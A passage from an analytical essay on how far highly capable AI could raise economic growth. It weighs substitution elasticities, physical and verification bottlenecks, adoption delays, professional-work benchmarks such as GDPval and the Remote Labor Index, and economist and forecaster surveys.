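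The gap comes almost entirely from σ. Barnett thinks a value around 10 is more likely than one below 1. With σ at 10, his production function implies that a hundred times as many remote workers would make the economy about 30 times larger, and a thousand times as many would make it about 300 times larger. No kind of work is essential at that value, so the economy can keep growing by shifting towards whatever remote workers can produce. Such an increase in remote workers would take tens of billions of digital workers running in data centres.

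Barnett's pessimistic case sets σ at 0.5. With a share of 34%, the weak-link formula then gives an economy 1.5 times as large. He also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move into hands-on jobs, which enlarges that workforce by about a quarter and makes the economy about 1.9 times its original size. Over a decade, that would mean average growth of about 7% a year, whereas a tenfold increase would take more than 25% a year. Under Jones and Tonetti's assumptions, the same change spread over a decade would add less than 2 percentage points a year to growth.

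### Evidence on substitution

Barnett's main evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers began working remotely in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, partly because millions of people stopped working altogether. He argues that GDP would have fallen much further if remote work were a poor substitute for in-person work. Fitting his model to the data gave a σ of 12.9, an estimate he says to take "with a huge grain of salt".

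The pandemic is weak evidence for a high σ, because most people who switched to remote work kept doing the same tasks. An accountant who works from her kitchen is still doing accounts, so her move doesn't show that more accounting could make up for a shortage of nurses. The tasks that went remote were also the easiest to move, and government spending supported output at the time.

Barnett acknowledges that the data might instead mean far more work can be done remotely than his classification suggests. He thinks the economic effect would be very large in either case, but this doesn't follow if σ is low. If AI could do work accounting for 60% of GDP and σ were 0.3, unlimited amounts of that work would make the economy 48% larger, far short of ten times its current size.

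His other evidence comes from studies of how easily employers replace unskilled workers with skilled ones. A review of 682 estimates of this elasticity of substitution, from 72 studies, found that most fell between 1 and 3, and that the true value was probably closer to 4 after correcting for selective publication. The comparison is relevant because college-educated workers do more of the remote work, but only loosely, since some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to work in person.

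Even a correct estimate of σ might not hold for a change as large as the one Barnett considers. A published reply to him describes an economy with two industries, accounting and bricklaying. Customers switch easily between the two industries' services, but each industry needs some remote work and some in-person work, and can hardly replace one with the other. When remote work first becomes cheaper, people buy more accounting, and σ for the whole economy appears to be 10. As remote work becomes abundant, accounting firms run short of the few people they need on site, and σ falls below 1. The economy still grows about fiftyfold if in-person work starts out as 1% of what accounting firms use, but it stops growing at about 2.3 times its original size if that share starts out at a quarter.

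The result therefore depends on how much hands-on work is mixed into jobs that look remote. Barnett's own data suggest a lot. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. A review of that literature found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are upper limits for σ between tasks, because replacing workers with machines partly changes who does a task, which is easier than doing without the task. At a σ of 0.7, the highest of these estimates, unlimited cognitive work would make the economy about 2.6 times larger, so the studies they cite don't rule out a large effect.

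Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to the owners of computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computers became cheap faster than people found new uses for them, as happened earlier with food. This is good evidence that σ has been below 1 for computing as used so far. It is weaker evidence about AI, because in their model the share would rise if computers took over new tasks quickly enough. A sustained rise would be an early sign that AI was taking over tasks that quickly.

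All of this evidence comes from changes much smaller than unlimited cognitive labour. Firms can also adapt more in twenty years than in one, so σ is probably higher over long periods. A value below 1 still seems more likely than 10, because so many jobs combine remote and hands-on tasks. But it matters a great deal whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.7, and we can't tell which from this evidence.

### Ways around the weak links

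The simulations could still be too pessimistic if σ is low. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that nothing about Jones and Tonetti's model is particularly "AI", and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. He was responding to the January draft, but the March draft keeps the features he criticises.

One of these is that new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In reality, a task that held back the whole economy would be extremely valuable to automate, so companies would concentrate their research on it. Farboodi and colleagues find something similar in their model of data and automation. When tasks are hard to substitute, investment flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. This is a strong objection to the slow pace of automation in the simulations, but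 it doesn't apply to tasks that machines can't do at any price.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment in AI. The model already lets people be replaced completely at any task machines can do, so digital workers would behave like another kind of machine. They would speed up growth if they multiplied or improved faster than machines have in the past, but they would not remove the limit set by tasks they couldn't do.

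His point about joint production may matter more. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never make people better at the tasks they keep. But an electrician might rewire a house twice as fast if an AI system worked out the circuits. If human tasks alone limited the economy, doubling what people achieved in them would double output. Jones and Tonetti set human improvement at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose "via introspection" to be consistent with their historical estimates. That rate determines long-run growth if people keep some tasks forever, and AI could easily change it.

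Coey also doubts that the past relationship between research spending and new ideas will hold once AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work. He notes that the model doesn't include any way for AI to speed up AI research in particular. He doesn't estimate how much faster growth would be, and he admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes one attempt to build them, a model by Davidson and colleagues in which output can become infinite despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough.

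The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model, including the σ of 0.2 used in a later version of the paper. Its author argues that σ stops mattering once no weak link needs human labour, so he disputes only how soon that will happen. He expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He reasons that AI became able to transfer learning from one task to another only about a decade ago, so automation data ending between 2017 and 2023 would barely show the effect.

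He is right that data from before a change can't show its consequences. But he offers no simulation, and only expects that Jones's model would produce his growth rates if it used his assumptions. His forecast also requires robots to become capable, affordable and numerous within a few years. He expects shortages of energy and other resources to replace human labour as the limits on growth, but Jones's model leaves those shortages out.

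### Physical work

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for several decades or longer. Their examples are caring for a confused dementia patient overnight, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a sensitive business deal and playing professional sport. Only the negotiation could happen entirely on a screen. AI that surpassed people in nearly all cognitive domains might be able to handle that. It might also know exactly how to rewire the building, but it would still need a robot or a person to do the physical work.

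Physical work is probably the largest weak link that such a system would leave. If physical work earns the half of labour income that doesn't go to cognitive work, it receives about a third of GDP, and unlimited thinking can add only 19% to the economy at a σ of 0.3. Adding good, cheap robots would bring the economy close to full automation, where growth could accelerate. The economic effect therefore depends greatly on how long those robots would take to follow.

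Driverless cars are a discouraging precedent. Jones points out that they still haven't replaced most drivers, more than twenty years after the 2005 driverless race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But for most of that time, engineers had nothing like top-expert-dominating AI to write the control software and design better robot hands and motors. Bayesian Investor says that software is no longer the main obstacle and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering. If so, superhuman engineers would shorten the delay, but someone would still have to test the designs and build the factories.

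*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies Restrepo's analysis of bottleneck work to physical tasks and separates two cases. If the world's computing power eventually stops growing, people can keep a physical task simply because automating it would take too much computing. If computing power grows without limit, they keep it only if no finite amount would be enough to automate it. It is hard to think of such a task, since human bodies already do physical tasks with finite resources. This suggests that physical work is more likely to hold the economy back for years or decades than forever, though the paper only assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks.

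### Checking what AI produces

People may also have to check AI's work before anyone can rely on it. Checking takes up little of most people's time today, so it hardly counts in a calculation based on current spending. But checking could become the main limit once the work itself costs almost nothing to produce.

Suppose a programmer takes ten hours to write software and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If AI writes the software instantly, people can produce eleven times as much reviewed software in the same number of working hours. If the review takes three hours because nobody in the office wrote the code or knows how it works, they can produce less than four times as much.

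Better AI might not remove this limit. People might keep checking AI systems' work because they don't trust the systems, even if a system that surpassed top experts in nearly every cognitive domain would presumably be a better reviewer. Someone who doubts one system's answer has little reason to accept a second system's approval, especially if the two are copies and make the same mistakes.

How much the need for checking matters depends on the work. Ordinary software can check a formal mathematical proof, however clever the system that wrote it, and an engineer can test a new beam by loading it until it breaks. But it may take years to find out whether a medical treatment or a business strategy works. Checking also differs from physical work because people can skip it. A house can't have working lights until someone wires it, but a company under pressure from competitors can release software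 without reviewing it. The company would avoid the delay but accept whatever mistakes reviewers would have caught.

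## What stands between a capable system and its use

To put a capable machine to use, someone has to build and sell a product around it, the buyers have to change how they work, and someone has to take responsibility for the results. The growth models discussed so far mostly leave out these steps and assume that firms use a machine as soon as it can do a task more cheaply than a person. If the steps take decades, AI could surpass people in nearly all cognitive domains long before it changed much.

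### From invention to changed organisations

In *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of ability would bring sudden economic effects, because ability is only the start of a longer process. Once a better model has been invented, developers have to turn it into products for particular kinds of customer, such as code editors that help programmers check what an AI has written. For those products to spread, companies have to train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adjust the law. They expect everything after invention to happen at human speed, however fast AI research goes. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread.

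They also think that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system, because it compares AI with people at their jobs. In their example, medical research includes running experiments on people, which society won't let AI systems do freely on a large scale. A system could therefore know more than any medical researcher and still be unable to do the job. Testing the system alone in a laboratory wouldn't reveal this.

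This is mainly an argument about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% a year, and that it mattered because it lasted for decades. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI specifies how large the change must be but sets no deadline, so AI that took 40 years to spread could still meet it. Slow adoption alone doesn't show that AI able to surpass humans in nearly all cognitive domains would fail to transform the world.

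They have other reasons to doubt the long-run effect. Laws and institutions already block simpler kinds of growth, such as building more public infrastructure, and they think broad automation would require far greater changes. They add that if steam power had been enough to cause an industrial revolution, the Roman Empire would have had one. They answer "Maybe" when asked whether AGI could eventually raise growth to 10% a year. Besides doubting that great breadth is sufficient, they doubt that it is necessary, because they expect AI's transformative effects to appear long before it matches people in every respect.

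### Limits on what intelligence can do

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is much more optimistic but also expects delays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Each copy can use a computer as a remote worker would, carry out tasks that last weeks, and work perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

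An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much a given project would gain from more intelligence, and what it would run short of instead. He lists five limits:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments that build on one another have to happen in sequence.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists already have many theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
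- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human institutions.** Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people and governments are slow to change their habits. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has greatly reduced the impact of nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

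Physical law is the only absolute limit. Amodei expects AI to find ways around the other limits over time, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace some animal experiments or by helping to improve the clinical trial system. AI would therefore achieve less at first than its level of intelligence suggests, but more later.

His best evidence that intelligence is scarce comes from biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The gene-editing method CRISPR uses part of a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general. That delay is hard to explain by slow experiments alone.

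CRISPR is easier to recognise as a missed opportunity now that we know it worked. A biologist in 1990 could have pursued many other oddities of bacteria, and most would have led nowhere. Still, millions of capable researchers could pursue many of them at once, at least where the experiments were cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the premise that a shortage of new findings is what holds science back.

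They also object to how Amodei defines his system. Writing excellent novels is a capability, but ordering laboratory materials and giving people instructions require access that someone has to grant. They call this access "power", and they think people can withhold it however capable a system becomes. For example, a university could refuse to let an AI order chemicals even if it were the best chemist in the world. The definition therefore assumes that part of the adoption problem is already solved.

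### Whether AI could do the work of adoption

People had to redesign factories around electric motors. AI that surpassed people in nearly all cognitive domains could do much of the equivalent work itself, because building a product, writing a training course, planning a reorganisation and drafting a regulation are all cognitive tasks. It could do them for thousands of firms at once, so past technologies may be a poor guide to how long it would take to spread.

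Copying AI systems would help too. An insurer that hires a thousand people to handle claims has to train each one. If it adapted one AI system to the job, it could run a thousand copies without training them separately. When the rules changed, it could update all the copies together.

The same generality weakens another of Narayanan and Kapoor's points, that people will move to tasks that machines can't yet do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) observe in *Remote Labor Index* that electronic calculators replaced people who did arithmetic for a living but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. They argue that AI able to do all of today's remote work would probably have general skills, and so could also do new jobs as they appeared. This argument applies less to people who move into hands-on work.

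AI companies adopt AI quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's research teams used about three eight-hour days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. A Russian-language report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that in October the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from $1,500 in September. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power.

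These figures come from the company that sells the agents, and hours of agent work don't measure how much useful work gets done. OpenAI is also close to an ideal customer. Its researchers understand the tools, most of their work is already on computers, and they rarely need an outsider's permission to change how they do it. A hospital or a bank would find it much harder to adopt agents.

However, AI might not need to reach every hospital and bank to have a large effect. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) say they believe, but have not shown, that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mostly from sectors that can profitably use the most advanced systems, such as chip design, finance and software, rather than from the whole economy. If they are right, AI could change a few important sectors while most firms have hardly started using it. Whether that would transform everything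 else depends on the weak links between sectors.

The idea that AI could manage its own adoption is most convincing for software and other work whose results customers can judge quickly. New companies could organise around AI from the start and take business from older firms that were slow to change. The idea is much less convincing where the delay comes from people deciding whether to allow something. An AI system could write an application to a medical regulator in a minute, but the regulator would still take time to decide, and a patient might still refuse treatment. The system would also have to learn how a firm really works, much of which nobody has written down, and employees who expected it to replace them would have little reason to explain it.

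Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a stronger case about permission than about labour. They doubt that AI agents will ever be "drop-in replacements" that firms can use without careful evaluation, and they expect businesses to have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight. They concede that AI might be able to improve itself without limit and that this could have some sudden effects, but they would still expect widespread use to follow more slowly.

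### What tests of professional work measure

No AI can yet do nearly all cognitive work, so evidence about adoption has to come from current systems, which still fail at a lot of ordinary work. A firm may not use one of these systems because the firm is slow to change or because the system isn't good enough, and only slowness would delay the adoption of a much better system. Tests of professional work show how much of this non-use is due to the systems' limited ability, though two of the best-known tests have very different results.

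*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote based on their own work. The tasks cover mainly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Other experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by people and by AI, spending more than an hour on each comparison. Mazeika and colleagues, in a test from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, instead collected projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly through the platform Upwork. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's.

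Each score in the table is the share of tasks on which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's. The February figures come from *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison for Epoch AI.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
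| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

Later results cast doubt on one reason Brand and Burnham give for the difference, the length of the projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, AI systems are at least as successful on the index's long projects as on its short ones. They can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

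The type of output probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects such as back-end programming because evaluators had to be able to see or hear the finished work in a web browser. That skewed their test towards visual work, which AI does less well than text. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, where AI is strongest. Neither score is a good estimate of the share of all remote work that AI can do, and the true share could lie anywhere between them.

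A poor setup also lowered the early Remote Labor Index scores. The AI systems had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. In the latest tests they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent criticised their work before they submitted it. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Fable 5 model completed 15.8% of the projects, ahead of its Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the rise since launch must come from the better setup. But Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with a setup that had already been improved, so the models have improved too. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard still has Fable 5 in first place and lists no later model, so the best current systems may well do better.

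Counting projects can also exaggerate how much paid work AI could take over. The best system at launch completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total cost of all the projects ($1,720 of roughly $144,000).

Both tests leave out much of what makes adoption hard. GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, though Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out what a task requires often takes effort. They also excluded tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or talking to other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that involve dealing with the client. Even a perfect score on both would not show that a firm could simply replace its staff with AI. Brand and Burnham expect that people would spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers who use AI already do.

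AI can't yet take over the checking either. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about the average success of older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had completed 17.9% of the projects, almost three times the human evaluators' figure, though it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator. Its 3D model was crude, but a judge could see that only by opening the file in the right program.

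Epoch AI ran a more realistic test by giving AI systems its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The systems had to find the relevant background themselves, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newer versions named in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. Even an organization with every incentive to understand AI therefore had good reason not to hand its work over, because the systems didn't do the work well enough.

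The freelance market also provides some evidence. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between services and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies profit from this kind of work, but the result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people will move to tasks that AI doesn't do. However, clients still need freelancers because current AI can't complete most projects alone, and many would have no reason to hire anyone if it could.

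## What economists and forecasters expect if such systems arrive

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups what would happen if AI became good enough to do nearly all mental work, which tests of current AI can't show. Between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who worked at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

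Respondents forecast the US economy in three possible futures, in which AI makes slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can compete with "the best human minds and workers, and can surpass them". AI researchers "collapse years-long research timelines into days, weeks, or months". No freelance programmer, call-centre worker, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform AI. A single AI agent can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, adapt it into a film and negotiate both contracts, while other agents run the publisher and the studio with the skill of highly competent chief executives. Robots can wash dishes and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, and do the most dexterous factory work. A capability counted only if AI was about as reliable as human professionals and cost no more than their salaries.

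This scenario goes further than AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive domains, because capable robots could also do the physical work that would otherwise remain a weak link. The scenario describes only what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay the use of AI.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, and every group thought it was the least likely of the three. The table shows the median forecasts, with company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts". Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

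| | Latest figure | Economists, no scenario assumed | Economists, rapid | AI experts, rapid | Superforecasters, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% | 54.6% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | 71.2% | 75% | 80% | 80% | 75% |

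The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario all have precedents in American history. Growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and labour force participation was below 60% in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. The richest tenth last held 80% of the wealth in 1939, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same survey. AI would cause about half of the forecast fall in participation, or ten million lost jobs, and an ageing population would cause most of the rest.

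The medians leave out a lot of uncertainty. The typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7% in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and found about a 14% chance that labor force participation would drop below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

The sample is also small and selective. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey. Only two of the famous economists they sought are in the final sample. The researchers gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists, who were under-represented. Without that adjustment, the economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s would have been 4% instead of 3.5%.

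### Whether such growth would be transformative

An extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over 25 years. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 on the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion the economists expect with no scenario assumed. The same method gives about $71 trillion on the AI experts' forecast for the rapid scenario, 62% more than the same $43.7 trillion. Over 25 years, constant annual growth of 2.5% would multiply the economy by 1.9, growth of 3.5% by 2.4, and growth of 5% by 3.4. Growth of 30%, which Davidson calls explosive, would multiply it by about 700.

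The industrial revolution replaced near-stagnation with lasting growth. On Davidson's figures, world growth increased about tenfold between 1400 and the early twentieth century. The economists' median forecast, a rise from 2.5% to 3.5%, would increase the growth rate by only 40%, which falls well short of what Karnofsky and Muehlhauser mean by "transformative". It better fits the middle level of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme, alongside electricity and the internal combustion engine. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is harder to classify. It would roughly double the growth rate, and decades of growth near 5% would break the 150-year trend in US income per head, as their scheme's highest level requires.

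In the rapid scenario, AI could do most paid work for no more than people cost, which comes close to meeting Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages. But the median economist expects something more like the post-war boom than the transition Karnofsky thought likely.

GDP could leave out part of the change, but the economists don't seem to expect people's lives to improve much in ways it doesn't measure. Americans rated their lives at 6.7 out of 10 on average in 2024, and the economists' median forecast for 2050 in the rapid scenario is 6.5.

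### Disagreement about effects and disagreement about pace

Economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic future mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this claim by separating the sources of variation in the forecasts. Suppose someone picks a scenario at random, according to the probabilities that economists gave, then an economist, and then one of the outcomes that this economist thought possible. The table shows how much each of four sources contributes to the variation in the result.

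| Source of variation among economists | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is unsure what a given scenario would do | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| They disagree about what a given scenario would do | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| They disagree about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

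Disagreement about AI's effects explains dozens of times as much of the variation in economists' forecasts as disagreement about how fast AI will advance. Economists who accept the same scenario still disagree about how fast firms would adopt the technology, whether new jobs would replace lost ones, and how governments would respond.

The method could have produced the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which one forecaster puts the chance of rapid progress at 40% and another at 10%, and both expect such progress to raise growth from about 2% to between 6% and 8%. Disagreement about pace then accounts for 11% of the variation, and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%.

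The economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of less than 17%, while another quarter gave it at least 60%. This disagreement barely affects their growth forecasts, because most expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. Their disagreement with people who predict explosive growth is therefore largely about economics, and better AI benchmark scores alone would not resolve it.

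Some of the apparent disagreement about AI's effects may still be disagreement about AI itself. The scenarios combine mental and physical abilities, and respondents who didn't follow the descriptions exactly usually assumed faster progress in thinking than in robotics. Two people could therefore both accept "rapid progress" but imagine AI with different abilities.

### From capability to wages and unemployment

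*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that calculates output, wages and unemployment in 2030 from explicit assumptions about AI. The Anthropic Institute published it in September 2026. The institute's parent company, Anthropic, sells the AI model Claude and has a commercial interest in people expecting AI to be powerful. The economic model also uses records of Claude use to estimate how much work AI affects today. However, Korinek and colleagues don't claim that any scenario is likely, and readers can change the assumptions in an online version.

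The calculation starts with the share of work that AI can affect, measured by wages, the share of that work for which people actually use it, and the productivity gain when they do. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can affect 30% of all work and people use it for 40% of that, so AI is involved in 12% of the economy's work. The gain on each use is 0.45 in logarithms, or about 57%. Since wages make up 60% of income, productivity across the whole economy rises by

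0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. GDP rises by 8.3%, because firms also invest in more computers and other capital.

The model then calculates who receives the gains. Workers keep the tasks that AI helps them with, but when AI does a task alone, the money that used to pay the worker goes to the owners of capital. Displaced office workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and unemployment rises because retraining takes time, for example from software engineer to electrician.

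| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
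| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Even the extreme scenario stops short of AI doing nearly all mental work. AI could affect roughly 80% of the work in cognitive occupations, which make up about 62% of employment, but would be used for only about half of it. Total labour income would be almost the same as without AI, and nearly all the extra output would go to the owners of capital. Because the model leaves out advances in robotics, wages in this scenario rise sharply for electricians and others whose work AI can't do.

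The United States has not grown by 15% in a year since the Second World War, and in the model such growth would not last long, because it comes from AI spreading quickly through cognitive work and must slow as the remaining work runs out. Faster research contributes little, raising the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues consider that figure a likely lower bound, because their model omits some ways research could speed up automation. In the extreme scenario, a lasting transition would depend on what followed, especially in robotics and research.

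The effects on workers are even less certain than the effect on output. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, average wages would be 9.7% higher than without AI. This assumes that a 1% rise in the return on capital increases the capital stock by 3%. If it increased the stock by only 1%, average wages would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If wages for cognitive work adjusted immediately, they would fall by 42%, but unemployment would stay close to 3%. If they adjusted very slowly, they would not fall much, but unemployment would reach 15%.

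The growth rates in each scenario depend on an assumption about how quickly AI spreads. Jones and Tonetti extrapolated the past pace of automation in their simulations and found much slower growth in the main case. Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI. The median forecast the model produced from their answers was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI.

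### Low estimates that assume limited AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect. According to Karger and colleagues, he concluded that realistic near-term adoption would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 0.7% over ten years.

Acemoglu's method resembles the productivity calculation above, which multiplies the amount of affected work by the savings on that work. With the modest scenario's assumptions, that calculation also gives 0.7%, though by 2030. With the extreme scenario's assumptions, the same formula gives 14%, or 20 times as much.

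Acemoglu's estimate is low because he thinks most of the tasks current AI might affect are worth little, or that AI can't yet do them reliably. Even if he is right, AI that did nearly all cognitive work reliably could have an enormous effect. His result is a good reason to doubt that current systems will transform the economy soon, but it has almost no bearing on much more capable ones. The survey's rapid forecasts are a more serious challenge to the idea that such AI would be transformative, because respondents had to assume it already existed.

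### Whether the respondents accepted the premise

The economists expected modest growth partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build, while an ageing population and trade wars could offset some of the gains. Several economists noted that no developed country has sustained growth above 10%. Even the computer boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This record deserves a lot of weight, because forecasts that new technology would break the American growth trend have repeatedly been wrong.

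However, each of those technologies left people with plenty of work that machines couldn't do, whereas the rapid scenario leaves very little. Some of the economists' other answers are hard to reconcile with that scenario. They expected white-collar workers to make up about 20% of the labour force in 2050, the same as now, even though AI would have been better than any paralegal or bookkeeper for two decades. Their forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 also didn't clearly change when they assumed rapid progress.

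Their income forecasts are also odd. The median forecast for a typical household's income in 2050 was $100,000 after inflation, only 24% more than in 2023, while their growth forecasts imply an economy 2.3 times its 2025 size by then. Both forecasts could be correct if most of the gains went to richer households, but the respondents may have answered each question separately, starting from its recent trend. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the forecasts too closely to the past.

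The scenario also only had to be a better match than the other two. A respondent could therefore imagine a world just past the halfway point between moderate and rapid progress, where AI still couldn't do some of what the rapid scenario described. The survey covered growth in 2025–29 and 2045–49, but not in the years between, when firms would probably be adopting the new systems fastest. Someone who expected a boom in the 2030s followed by a slowdown could have given the same answers as someone who expected no boom.

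Wording can greatly affect the answers in such surveys. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for AI automating every occupation was 69 years later than the median date for it outperforming people at every task. Respondents may imagine a machine passing a series of tests when asked about tasks, but imagine replacing a nurse or a manager they know when asked about occupations. The rapid scenario mostly describes what AI can do, so economists could accept all of it and still expect most jobs to survive when asked about employment.

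They could also be right about that. An employer might keep paralegals because a court requires them or clients prefer them, and nothing in the scenario rules this out. The AI experts probably found the scenario easier to imagine than the economists did, yet their median of 5.3% is still far below explosive growth, which is some evidence against it. But the AI experts saw the same historical charts and may also have had difficulty imagining a world with so little need for human work.

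The median forecasts are therefore better evidence about very capable AI that spreads gradually and leaves many people employed than about AI that can replace almost everyone. They give good reason to doubt that capability alone would quickly produce explosive growth. They are much weaker evidence about an economy that had fully adopted such systems, for which history offers no close comparison.

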